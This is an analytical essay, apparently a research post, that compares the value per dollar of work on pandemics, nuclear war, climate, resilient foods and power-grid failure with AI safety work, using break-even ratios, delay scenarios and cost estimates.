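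Most of the climate programme's value depends on the transition stalling. If it only slows down, and the slowdown ends in 2040, the emissions cuts lose about two-thirds of their value, while the pandemic stockpile loses 22%. If the transition is patchy and AI deals with the climate within ten years, the cuts lose 78% of their value.

The straight-line rise is an assumption. If the climate were equally likely to pass a point of no return in any year, the cuts would be worth 1.1 millionths, and 55% of that would come from delay. The calculation also leaves out people killed by floods and heat in cases where civilisation survives, though preventing those deaths is the main reason for most climate spending. McAleese adds that severe climate change could increase international tension and make countries desperate enough to take risks with new technology, which would make an AI slowdown harder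 to agree on.

### When waiting lowers total risk

Whether a slowdown is desirable depends on how much risk the extra years add. In a 2022 analysis, McAleese favours delay only if AI risk is high relative to all other risks combined. The analysis uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, and step risks, which come with a single event such as the launch of a new technology. Nuclear war is a state risk, and McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk.

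The condition is easiest to derive as a comparison of yearly rates. Let a be the chance that the transition ends in takeover if it happens now, and d the amount by which one more year of preparation lowers that chance. The chance of reaching an aligned future is 1 - a now, and (1 - h) × (1 - a + d) after a year's wait. Leaving out the tiny product of h and d, waiting is better if:

d > h × (1 - a)

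The factor 1 - a appears because a war in the extra year causes a loss only in worlds where the transition would have gone well. Bostrom credits the same rule to a 2021 model by Binder, in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional growth rate of the chance of success exceeds the background risk.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for state risks add up to only 0.003% a year, so McAleese concluded that humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. The total at that rate would be about 3%. In McAleese's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as other risks are below 1% a year, but this cutoff leaves out the factor 1 - a, the chance that AI doesn't cause an existential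 catastrophe. Including it raises the cutoff to about 2%, which strengthens the case for waiting.

Other step risks make the answer less clear. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks add up to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese infers that speeding up AI might be better if these risks exceed AI risk or are growing. But comparing totals for a century doesn't show whether to wait one more year. Spread evenly, 8% is less than 0.1% a year, which is less than a tenth of McAleese's one-point gain from waiting. But the risks may not be spread evenly. If some new technology were going to make mass murder easy in 2045, waiting from 2044 to 2046 could add several percentage points of risk, while waiting from 2027 to 2029 would add none of that risk.

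One reader of McAleese's analysis doubted that cutting risk from 2% to 1% would take as little time as cutting it from 50% to 49%. McAleese had assumed that a growing number of researchers would offset diminishing returns, but added a flattening curve to the graph. If each year removes 2% of the remaining takeover risk and other risks total 0.1% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once takeover risk falls to about 5%. That fits the surprise expressed in *a simple model of agi deployment risk* at how easily AI risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

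The same reader questioned whether aligned AI would remove all other risks. If it would remove only half of them, only that half belongs in h, because the rest continues whether or not humanity waits. Another reader pointed out that governments might go to war against an AI that was only slightly superhuman, which would cause a spike in risk around the transition.

Newer estimates of d differ enormously. The last column gives the highest yearly non-AI risk at which waiting would still pay.

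| Estimate | Takeover risk | Length of delay | Highest yearly risk at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the debate about pausing AI | 29%, falling by 0.01 to 0.1 points | 1 year | 0.014% to 0.14% |
| McAleese, 2022 | 50% to 49% | 1 year | 2% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 50% to 15% | 10 years | 5% |
| Gan, 2026 | 75% to 8% | up to 1 year | 73% |

(The 29% is the example's two-in-seven chance of takeover without delay. Kokotajlo said only that loss of control is more likely than not in a race, so 50% is the bottom of his range.)

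On Ord's figures, the yearly risk to compare with these estimates is 0.036%, or about 0.17% if AI makes engineered pandemics five times as likely. Waiting is clearly worthwhile on three of the estimates. On the guess from the pause debate, it may or may not be worthwhile at 0.036%, and it is not worthwhile at 0.17%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. The 8% is what remains at the lowest research productivity for which this plan meets its safety and timing requirements. Gan took the inputs, including the 75%, from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and stresses that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. The model also gives AI its own state risk, since a misaligned system already in use has more chances to do harm the longer people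 run it. Slowing down adds months of that risk without making it any less dangerous to build stronger systems. A pause in which companies did no safety research could therefore make d negative. The large gains in the last two rows of the table come as much from what people do with the time as from the time itself.

Waiting is harder to justify for people alive today. Bostrom's figure of 40 years of average remaining life corresponds to a yearly chance of death of about 2.5%, which replaces h in the condition. McAleese's estimate of one percentage point a year is then too low to justify waiting, but Kokotajlo's is still high enough. In Bostrom's fuller calculations, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

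### Slowdowns proposed and tried in 2026

Slowing AI down became a serious proposal inside the industry this year, but the measures companies have taken have been very brief. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately and asks the American government to support work on them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei saw little value in the idea in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

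Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

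The AI Futures Project estimated how much such measures would delay AI itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians, all with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-90 day wait | about 2 months | 3.5-5 months |

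The six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, but so far it has adopted the rule only as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near a cliff in fog.

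For a funder of pandemic or nuclear work, three days adds a negligible 0.4% to a two-year window. Five months adds about a fifth, which is worth including in T but isn't a delay scenario. A longer slowdown probably needs a deal with China. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, which limits how long one country could wait alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes global enforcement and warns that even a five-year pause might not be enough.

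Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5-20%. They advocate the plan, so the top of that range may be too high, though Amodei's sequel mentions new American steps towards an AI incident hotline with China. If the transition would otherwise come within two years, the slowdown accounts for 30% of the 1% programme's value at a 5% chance and 67% at a 20% chance.

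Those figures leave out a technical stall. In Lifland's August forecast, the slowest 10% of outcomes fall in 2070 or later, which suggests how likely a stall might be. If a slowdown and a 40-year stall each have a 10% chance, and a transition within two years has the remaining 80%, the slowdown and stall together account for 73% of the programme's value.

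## Finding the break-even point against AI safety work

In the three-scenario example, cutting non-AI risk by 1% is worth 0.000109, and lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0099. The second is a larger proportional cut, because one percentage point is 5% of the takeover risk. A fairer comparison would cut both risks by the same proportion and then account for the cost of each cut.

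By the formulas in the second section, cutting takeover risk by a fraction r gains r × p(takeover) × (1 - R) if an aligned future is worth 1 and a takeover 0. The same proportional cut in non-AI risk gains r × (sum of p × R × v). Dividing the first gain by the second gives the break-even ratio:

Break-even ratio = p(takeover) × (1 - R) / (sum over scenarios of p × R × v)

The R in the top line is the window risk in the aligned and takeover scenarios, which have the same length in the example. In that example, the ratio is 0.2 × 0.990 / 0.01086, or about 18. If a dollar of AI safety work cuts takeover risk by some fraction, a dollar of work on other risks has to cut those risks by about 18 times that fraction to do as much long-run good.

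When the yearly risk is low, a simpler version gives nearly the same answer:

Break-even ratio ≈ p(takeover) / (h × sum over scenarios of p × T × v)

The sum is now a number of years, weighted by how likely each scenario is and how good its future would be. In the example, the aligned scenario contributes 5 years and the delay scenario contributes 6, so the ratio is 0.2 / (0.001 × 11), again about 18. The ratio is inversely proportional to the hazard rate, so someone who thinks non-AI risks are ten times lower gets a ratio of about 180.

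The table changes one set of inputs at a time.

| Case | Gain from ending takeover risk | Gain from ending non-AI risk | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 0.198 | 0.0109 | 18 |
| Short timelines | 0.249 | 0.0039 | 64 |
| Long timelines | 0.097 | 0.0236 | 4 |
| Yearly risk of 1% | 0.181 | 0.0975 | 1.9 |
| Yearly risk of 0.17% | 0.197 | 0.0183 | 11 |
| Yearly risk of 0.036% | 0.199 | 0.0039 | 51 |
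| Delayed future worth 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.0051 | 39 |
| Takeover future worth 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.0113 | 14 |
| Prevented takeovers lead to delay | 0.096 | 0.0109 | 9 |

With short timelines, the chance of alignment is 65% and the chance of takeover is 25%, both within three years, and the remaining 10% goes to a 40-year delay. The weighted years fall from 11 to about four, half of them from the delay scenario. With long timelines, the chance of alignment is 60% and the chance of takeover is 10%, both after 30 years, and the chance of delay is 30%. Non-AI work then has 24 weighted years in which it can matter, and there is half as much takeover risk for AI safety work to remove.

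Work on non-AI risks is almost as valuable as AI safety work if the yearly risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe is 1%, but that implies a 63% chance of such a catastrophe within a century. Ord's estimates add up to 0.036% a year, or about 0.17% if AI makes engineered pandemics five times as likely. A factor of 11 to 51 in favor of AI safety work is therefore easier to defend than the factor of 1.9 at a 1% risk.

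The last row covers AI safety work that succeeds by slowing AI down. A prevented takeover then leads to a delayed future worth 0.5 instead of an aligned one, which halves the gain. The ratio also falls if non-AI work helps prevent takeovers. In the earlier case where a tenth of takeovers depended on a pathogen and biodefence stopped 1% of those, the benefit from preventing takeovers was 1.8 times the direct benefit, which would lower the ratio from 18 to 6.5.

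### What it costs to cut takeover risk

The best use of the next dollar depends on the cost of each cut as well as the ratio of 18, because equal proportional cuts may not cost the same. If a 1% cut in non-AI risk costs a hundredth as much as a 1% cut in takeover risk, non-AI work produces over five times as much expected value per dollar. If the two cost the same, it produces one-eighteenth as much.

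Since no trial can measure these costs, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives a rough estimate based on what the AI safety community may have achieved so far. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years, have lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. The resulting estimate is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point).

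The median cost is about $27 million per basis point, but an expected-value model needs the average risk reduction per dollar. That average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or $7.4 million per basis point. This figure is lower than the median because the average gives a lot of weight to the possibility that safety work is very effective. In the example, a 1% proportional cut in takeover risk is 20 basis points, so it would cost about $147 million.

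That figure is weak evidence because every input is a guess. It also measures the average effect of the money spent so far, while a funder needs to know what the next dollar would do. And it counts only the good that safety work has done. The post notes that the AI safety community may also have done harm, because the rationality community around it was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. SoGive, the charity that commissioned the work, suspects that the safety community has removed more risk than the figure assumes, with fewer people, which would lower the cost per basis point.

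*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025), an economics paper, implies a much higher price. Its baseline case assumes that money can remove at most half of AI risk, and that spending a full year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove half of that half. On these assumptions, a 1% proportional cut in AI risk costs roughly $800 billion, more than 5,000 times the $147 million above.

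Jones estimated how much a whole country should spend, and assumed how effective the spending would be. In the simulations, the share of the risk that money can remove varies from 0 to 100%. The formula gives almost the same return on the first billion dollars as on the hundredth, so it leaves out the unusually cost-effective opportunities that a small donor looks for. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but that the larger figures depend on how effective the spending is. A charity choosing between grants should therefore give the $800 billion figure little weight, though it shows how much room there is for disagreement.

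### What it costs to cut each of the other risks

The break-even ratio varies widely between hazards because Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics far above the rest. The table uses Ord's risk estimates with the example's scenarios. As in the delay calculations, climate risk rises in a straight line from zero, and defences against asteroids and volcanoes take five years to build. The last column shows the most that a 1% cut in each risk could cost and still match AI safety work at $147 million.

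| Risk | Break-even ratio | Highest price for a 1% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics, five times as likely because of AI | 11 | $14 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 54 | $2.7 million |
| Nuclear war | 1,800 | $80,000 |
| Climate change | 6,900 | $21,000 |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | 25,000 | $6,000 |

The published cost of reducing pandemic risk is far above these limits, but it was not meant to represent the best available work. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring every country's health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They assumed that a century of this spending, about $250 billion, would cut existential risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat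 medical countermeasures.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected that much cheaper options existed. They pointed out that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie later took charge of biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, and in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours he described a plan that his team thinks could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes. Its four parts are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical treatments. The first three are mainly meant to keep society running until the treatments arrive.

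The equipment is cheap. According to *The Four Pillars*, an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask, filters out 99% of particles, costs less than $50 and can be used for six months without new filters. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5. Snyder-Beattie thinks that about $50 million could protect Norway, or roughly $9 a person.

At $9 per respirator, equipping all eight billion people would cost about $72 billion. If this halved the risk, each 1% reduction would cost $1.4 billion, which is over 170 times cheaper than in the 2017 paper but still at least 100 times too expensive to match AI safety. The plan can only compete if protecting a small part of the world is enough. If $500 million halved the risk, each 1% reduction would cost $10 million, which is too much at Ord's rate but cheap enough if AI has made engineered pandemics five times as likely. That sum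 would buy respirators for about 56 million people, or 0.7% of humanity. The key question, which engineers could study, is whether that many protected people could keep food, power and medicine going.

Cotra took the 1-3% figure for biological risk from a colleague, Snyder-Beattie, whose own estimates give a similar answer. He argues that the tractability and neglectedness of biosecurity work could still outweigh a 30% risk of extinction from AI. Dividing 30% by 1-3% gives a ratio of 10 to 30. But an AI takeover will later occur in some of the worlds saved from a pandemic, which raises the ratio to between 14 and 42.

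The evidence on how hard biological risk is to reduce is mixed. Snyder-Beattie guesses that scientists' agreement not to build mirror bacteria has cut the danger from them by half to three-quarters. If that is even roughly right, a few scientists reduced risk more by talking to one another than most grant programmes could hope to. But a researcher made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, while the United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. Defences that work against only one pathogen are therefore poor value, which is an argument for respirators and clean air, since they protect against many.

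Snyder-Beattie wants to carry out the plan in about two and a half years. In the short-timelines case, that leaves only six months of protection before an aligned transition, which raises the ratio from 64 to about 115 unless AI safety work takes effect equally slowly.

For nuclear war, the best available cost estimate comes from the $500 million campaign on AI in nuclear command systems that Williams and colleagues asked about. Each 1% cut in the risk would cost $250 million on the experts' answers and about $2.4 billion on the superforecasters'. Even the lower figure is about 3,000 times the $80,000 limit. Other nuclear projects could be much cheaper, but probably not by enough to close that gap. Snyder-Beattie also uses nuclear weapons as the example of a threat that defenders can't stop however much they spend, so the work has to rely on politics rather than equipment.

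A $20 billion system that halved the risk from asteroids would cost $400 million for each 1% reduction, and asteroids make up only about a hundredth of the natural risk in the table. The limit for climate work is $21,000, and the field already receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so there can't be many opportunities that cheap left.

### Whether the money or the people are scarce

Neglectedness may help biosecurity make up the difference. If each doubling of a field's resources cuts its risk by the same proportion, the cut from the next worker or dollar is inversely proportional to the resources the field already has. Snyder-Beattie counts fewer than 100 people working full-time on the worst biological scenarios. If 3,000 work on the most important challenges from AI, the next person in biosecurity achieves a proportional cut about 30 times as large, which more than offsets a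 ratio of 11 but not one of 54.

The advantage is much smaller for money. Maxime Riché, a researcher who studies longtermist priorities, found that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants in 2024 were about 22% of its AI grants. By the same reasoning, the next dollar would achieve only about 4.6 times as much in biosecurity as in AI. Averaged over 2022 to 2024, non-AI grants were about half of AI grants, which would make the advantage only twofold.

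Ajeya Cotra thinks AI risk matters much more overall, but suggests that a number of generalists should move from AI to biosecurity, which has more straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that people at the frontier of biosecurity have a clear plan and funding but lack entrepreneurial people who can run a large project on their own. If so, someone choosing a career could do more good in biosecurity, even if a donor with the same beliefs would do more good by funding AI safety.

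Cotra's reasons also depend on the person. Engineers and people who want quick feedback may fit biosecurity better, while AI safety needs specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy. The assumption about doublings is only a convention. A field can be small because it is neglected or because it has few good projects, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

### Counting only people alive today

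The hazards rank differently for a government that wants to protect its present citizens. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to calculate what a 1% proportional cut in each risk would be worth to the American government. It values a life at $7 million and discounts the future by 3% a year. It also gives the expected number of American deaths from each extinction risk.

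The table gives the figures up to 2100. Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. Each ratio is the AI figure divided by the figure for another risk.

| Risk | Value of a 1% cut in catastrophe risk | Ratio | Expected American deaths from extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $5.9 billion | 1 | 1.5 million | 1 |
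| Nuclear war | $11.0 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 million | 5 |
| Biological | $5.0 billion | 1.2 | 0.05 million | 30 |
| Natural hazards | $0.1 billion | about 60 | 0.02 million | 75 |

For catastrophes, a 1% proportional cut in nuclear risk is as valuable as a 2% proportional cut in AI risk. The gap is wider up to 2030, with a 1% cut worth $9.7 billion for nuclear risk and $0.2 billion for AI risk, because the forecasters expected very little danger from AI before then.

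The extinction columns are closer to the longtermist comparison, but their ratio for nuclear war is still 5 instead of 1,800. Most of the difference comes from AI. An expected 1.5 million American deaths implies about a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI, a fiftieth of the 20% takeover risk in the example. A takeover need not cause extinction, and the forecasters made their estimates in 2022, before AI progress exceeded many people's expectations. A funder who still accepted the estimates would have a much weaker case for putting AI safety first, on any view of whose lives count.

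### If aliens would use the space anyway

Every ratio so far rests on the assumption that nothing would replace humanity's future if humanity died out. Riché questioned this in 2025. Longtermists value humanity's future so highly mainly because people might spread through space, but if they never do, other civilisations may eventually reach most of the same stars. Riché's best guess is that aliens would take 84% of the resources humanity would have used. If they created 90% as much value from each unit, as Riché assumes, about 75% of the value would survive human extinction.

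Riché's model writes the value of the future as:

U = S × A|S + (1 - S) × C

S is the chance that humanity becomes a spacefaring civilisation, and A|S is the chance that such a civilisation would be aligned. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. Riché sets C, the value that aliens would create in humanity's place, at 75% of A|S and then holds it fixed. Raising S is therefore worth A|S - C per unit, while the value of raising the chance of alignment doesn't depend on C.

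To compare how hard the probabilities are to change, Riché assumes that equal effort shifts the log-odds of any probability by the same amount. The change in a probability x is then proportional to x × (1 - x), so effort changes x most when it is near 50% and very little when it is near 0 or 100%. The score for work against extinction is (A|S - C) × S × (1 - S), and the score for alignment work is A|S × (1 - A|S).

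In the optimistic case, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. Aligned AI always takes humanity to space, and misaligned AI becomes spacefaring half of the time. The chance of a spacefaring outcome (S) is therefore 0.75, and the chance that AI is aligned given such an outcome (A|S) is two-thirds. The pessimistic case lowers the chance of alignment to 1% and keeps the other assumptions.

| Case | Work against extinction, no aliens | Work against extinction, aliens replace 75% | Alignment work |
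|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Pessimistic | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

Without aliens, alignment work is worth about twice as much as work on nuclear and biological risks in the optimistic case and about four times as much in the pessimistic one. With aliens, the ratios rise to about seven and sixteen.

Those gaps are too small, because the model doesn't include nuclear wars or pandemics. Riché assumes that humanity always becomes spacefaring if AI is aligned, so all of the 25% chance of failure in the optimistic case comes from misaligned AIs that never reach space. The model then counts nuclear and pandemic work as reducing that 25%. This overstates the work's tractability, because 25% is close to the middle of the probability range, where effort achieves most.

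The example's 1.87% chance of a non-AI catastrophe gives a more realistic result. Work to reduce it has a value of 0.0187 × 0.981 × 0.5, or about 0.009. The 0.5 is the chance that a rescued humanity builds an aligned spacefaring civilisation. Alignment work is then about 24 times as valuable in the optimistic case, or 97 times if aliens replace 75% of the value. In the pessimistic case without aliens, alignment work's advantage grows from four times to about 106 times.

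The log-odds assumption is more useful than the scores because it suggests that equal proportional cuts in different risks are not equally hard to achieve. Under this assumption, the same effort cuts a 1% risk and a 20% risk by nearly the same proportion, so the break-even ratio in the three-scenario example falls only from 18 to about 15. But if takeover is 90% likely, the proportional cut is only about a tenth as large as for a 1% risk. People who are very pessimistic about AI should therefore be cautious about assuming that a 1% cut in takeover risk is as easy to achieve as a 1% cut in pandemic risk.

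Replacement by aliens would also cut the programme's value in the three-scenario example by 84%, more than the 75% suggests, and raise the break-even ratio from 18 to about 115. The future in that example is worth 0.65 on average, so aliens would create 0.49 in humanity's place. Saving a delayed world, worth 0.5, then gains almost nothing. Saving a world that is heading for takeover does harm, because the misaligned AI would take space that aliens would have used better. By the same reasoning, Riché finds that work to keep a misaligned AI from spreading into space becomes valuable, scoring zero without aliens and 0.12 with them in the optimistic case.

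The 84% depends on a disputed view about how to make decisions. Riché says that it holds under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act shows about the choices of others like the person acting, so humanity's choice is evidence about what its exact copies elsewhere choose. Universes with many civilisations contain more copies, so they get more weight, and in those universes aliens would take most of the space.

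The claim that aliens would create about as much value as humans is even harder to check. Riché's 80% range runs from a quarter as much to twice as much. One reader objected that people have at least some control over what humans do in future. Riché replied that the claim concerns the value each civilisation can be expected to produce, and that control is a separate matter. The reply is fair, but human history gives little guidance about what aliens value, so the estimate rests mainly on having no reason to think humans are unusual.

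The argument does not apply to someone who counts only people alive today, or who expects humanity to stay on Earth. For a longtermist who gives it a 10% chance of being right, the example's break-even ratio rises from 18 to about 20. At a 50% chance, it rises to about 31.

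## Two published comparisons of disaster preparation with AGI safety

Two papers by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce compare the cost-effectiveness of preparing for a disaster with that of work on AGI safety. Preparation is more cost-effective in most versions of both comparisons. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) covers a world without working power grids, and *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) covers a world without enough sunlight to grow crops.

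A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, so most survivors of the explosions could starve. Resilient foods are those that people could still produce, such as mushrooms, seaweed, bacteria fed on natural gas, and sugar made from wood. The proposal is to spend roughly $100 million on research and planning before any war.

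An extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack or nuclear weapons exploded high above the ground could cut off electricity over large areas. Protecting the world's grids would cost around $100 billion, so the 2021 paper proposes a backup plan that would cost about $30 million. The plan includes shortwave radio stations with their own power, tested instructions for farming by hand, and plans for moving people closer to food and water.

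Both programmes aim to make it less likely that a catastrophe leads civilisation to collapse for good or recover with worse values. They therefore reduce the hazard rate by cutting the share of catastrophes that do permanent damage, not by making catastrophes less likely.

### How the models work

Each paper has one sub-model for the disaster and one for AGI safety, and both calculate how much of humanity's long-run potential a dollar preserves. For the disaster, the calculation is roughly:

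Gain per dollar = years of usefulness × yearly chance of the disaster × share of the future lost × share of that loss prevented / cost

Nobody knows the values of these inputs, so the models draw each one at random from a range, calculate the gain per dollar for preparation and for AGI safety, and repeat this 32,000 times. The "confidence" that preparation is better is the share of draws in which its gain per dollar is higher.

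Each paper runs the calculation with two sets of inputs. For resilient foods, one set combines Denkenberger's figures with a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the other. The table gives ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Input for resilient foods | Survey-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Years of usefulness | 5 to 50 | 30 to 150 |
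| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006% to 2% | 0.02% to 1.5% |
| Share of the future lost in such a war | 1% to 90% | 5% to 10% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 3% to 90% | 10% to 50% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 1% to 8% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Share of the future lost in such a shortfall | 0.03% to 40% | 0.001% to 0.1% |
| Cost | $26 to $190 million | $10 to $100 million |

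The food shortfalls are smaller disasters, such as a regional nuclear war or bad harvests on several continents at once. In the survey-based model, they matter about as much as full-scale nuclear war because they are more common and respondents thought humanity would lose 13% of its future to them on average. Sandberg's average was 0.03%, so by his estimate they are almost irrelevant.

The inputs for lost electricity differ just as much. Denkenberger's set uses a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, taken after a presentation on the subject. The poll implied that $30 million of preparation would prevent 40% of the long-run damage from a global loss of industry. Sandberg thought $50 million would prevent 3% of that damage.

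### What the models found

The table shows how many times as much good a dollar of preparation does as a dollar of AGI safety work, on average. The confidence that preparation does more good per dollar is in brackets.

| Model | Last dollar of the programme | Average dollar | A dollar spent now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey | 6 (84%) | 20 (92%) | 400 (98%) |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg | 4 (93%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (99%) |
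| Loss of electricity, poll | 20 (88%) | 100 (95%) | 5,000 (over 99%) |
| Loss of electricity, Sandberg | 0.05 (50%) | 0.2 (76%) | 20 (99%) |

The preprint of the foods paper gave slightly higher confidence than the journal version, with 86% for the last dollar and 99% for a dollar spent now in the survey-based model.

The last row shows why the confidence figures can mislead a funder who cares about expected value. In Sandberg's electricity model, the average dollar spent on preparation does more good than the average dollar spent on AGI safety in 76% of draws, but its mean benefit across all draws is only a fifth as large. This is because AGI safety work does very little in most draws and an enormous amount in a few. Denkenberger and colleagues think the confidence figures are more robust than the ratios, which is reasonable because a few extreme draws can change an average a lot. But an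 expected-value model compares averages, so this version favours AGI safety.

Both papers' figures for a dollar spent now assume that each doubling of spending brings the same gain, so the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Under $1 million had gone to resilient foods when the paper on them came out, so the first dollars look about 70 times as good as the 100 millionth. If the first few million bought only research that nobody could use without the later spending, those dollars would do much less good.

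To test the results, the four researchers moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety did better than a dollar spent on preparation now. For resilient foods, they had to move three inputs at once in the survey-based model and five in Sandberg's. For lost electricity, they had to move seven in the survey-based model and four in Sandberg's. They conclude that the case for funding preparation is robust within the models' assumptions.

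That conclusion depends on the ranges being wide enough, and the nuclear ranges are too narrow. In the survey-based model, the average yearly chance of war is 0.6% and the average loss is 42% of the future, which gives an expected loss of 0.25% of the future per year. Ord's estimate of the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 0.001%, which is 250 times lower. Even when the test lowers the chance of war to 0.0048%, the average loss of 42% gives twice Ord's figure. In Sandberg's model, the pessimistic chance of war and the average loss give slightly more than Ord's figure. The "pessimistic" end of both models is therefore close to a central estimate that many funders use.

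The survey-based model also conflicts with its own AGI sub-model. Including the smaller food shortfalls raises the yearly loss to about 0.64% of the future, or roughly 27% over 50 years. In the AGI sub-model, existential risk from all causes, including AI, is 16% over a century. Some of the 27% could be damage short of existential catastrophe, such as worse values, but such damage would have to make up much of the total for the two estimates to agree.

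### The AGI sub-model in 2026

The foods paper took its AGI sub-model from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The sub-model estimates AGI risk as a weighted average of two figures. The first, which gets two-thirds of the weight, is the 16% total risk multiplied by the share due to AGI, about a quarter. The second is a direct estimate of about 8%. The average is about 5.4%.

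The sub-model then assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous AGI arrives, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Each added researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually brings in others, for a total gain of 2.3 people. Multiplying the averages gives a cost of about $310 million for a 1% proportional cut in AGI risk, roughly twice the $147 million used for the break-even ratio. The risk estimates differ more, since the example's 20% chance of takeover is nearly four times the 5.4%.

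The papers' figure for total spending also needs updating. Both value the next dollar for AGI safety at a total of $3 billion, or 500 careers at $6 million each. Someone who helped produce both papers' estimates now expects far more than that, according to their comment on *Introducing Impact List*, a 2026 post about a ranking of philanthropists. Paying 3,000 people $150,000 a year for ten years would cost $4.5 billion, and AI companies pay many of their safety staff much more than that. A total of $10 billion is a plausible guess.

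The sub-model contains no date for AGI and counts risk over 100 years. In the survey-based model, the food programme stops being useful much sooner, which Denkenberger and colleagues justify partly by pointing out that AGI would either destroy humanity or provide much better technology. That is a good reason to end the programme's years of usefulness at the transition to AGI, but Sandberg's range of 30 to 150 years reflects how fast industry replaces its equipment and fits badly with AGI in the 2030s. Counting a few years after the transition might still be right, because AI's solution would take time to spread.

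In the three-scenario example, the transition comes after ten years in 70% of cases and after forty in the rest. This lowers the average number of useful years from 20 to 13 in the survey-based model and from 75 to 19 in Sandberg's. The papers also value a rescued future as if AI posed no danger to it. Weighting each year by the worth of the future that follows, with takeover worth 0 and delay worth half, lowers the averages further, to 8 years in the survey-based model and 11 in Sandberg's.

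Each sub-model mostly multiplies its inputs together, so changing an input by some factor changes the published ratio by about the same factor. The table applies the changes one after another to the ratio for the average dollar spent on resilient foods.

| Cumulative change | Survey-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Published ratio | 20 | 10 |
| Usefulness ends at the transition | 13 | 2.5 |
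| Rescued futures weighted by their worth | 8 | 1.5 |
| 20% chance of takeover instead of 5.4% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| $10 billion of safety spending instead of $3 billion | 7 | 1.3 |
| Ord's figure for nuclear war, smaller shortfalls left out | 0.01 | 0.04 |

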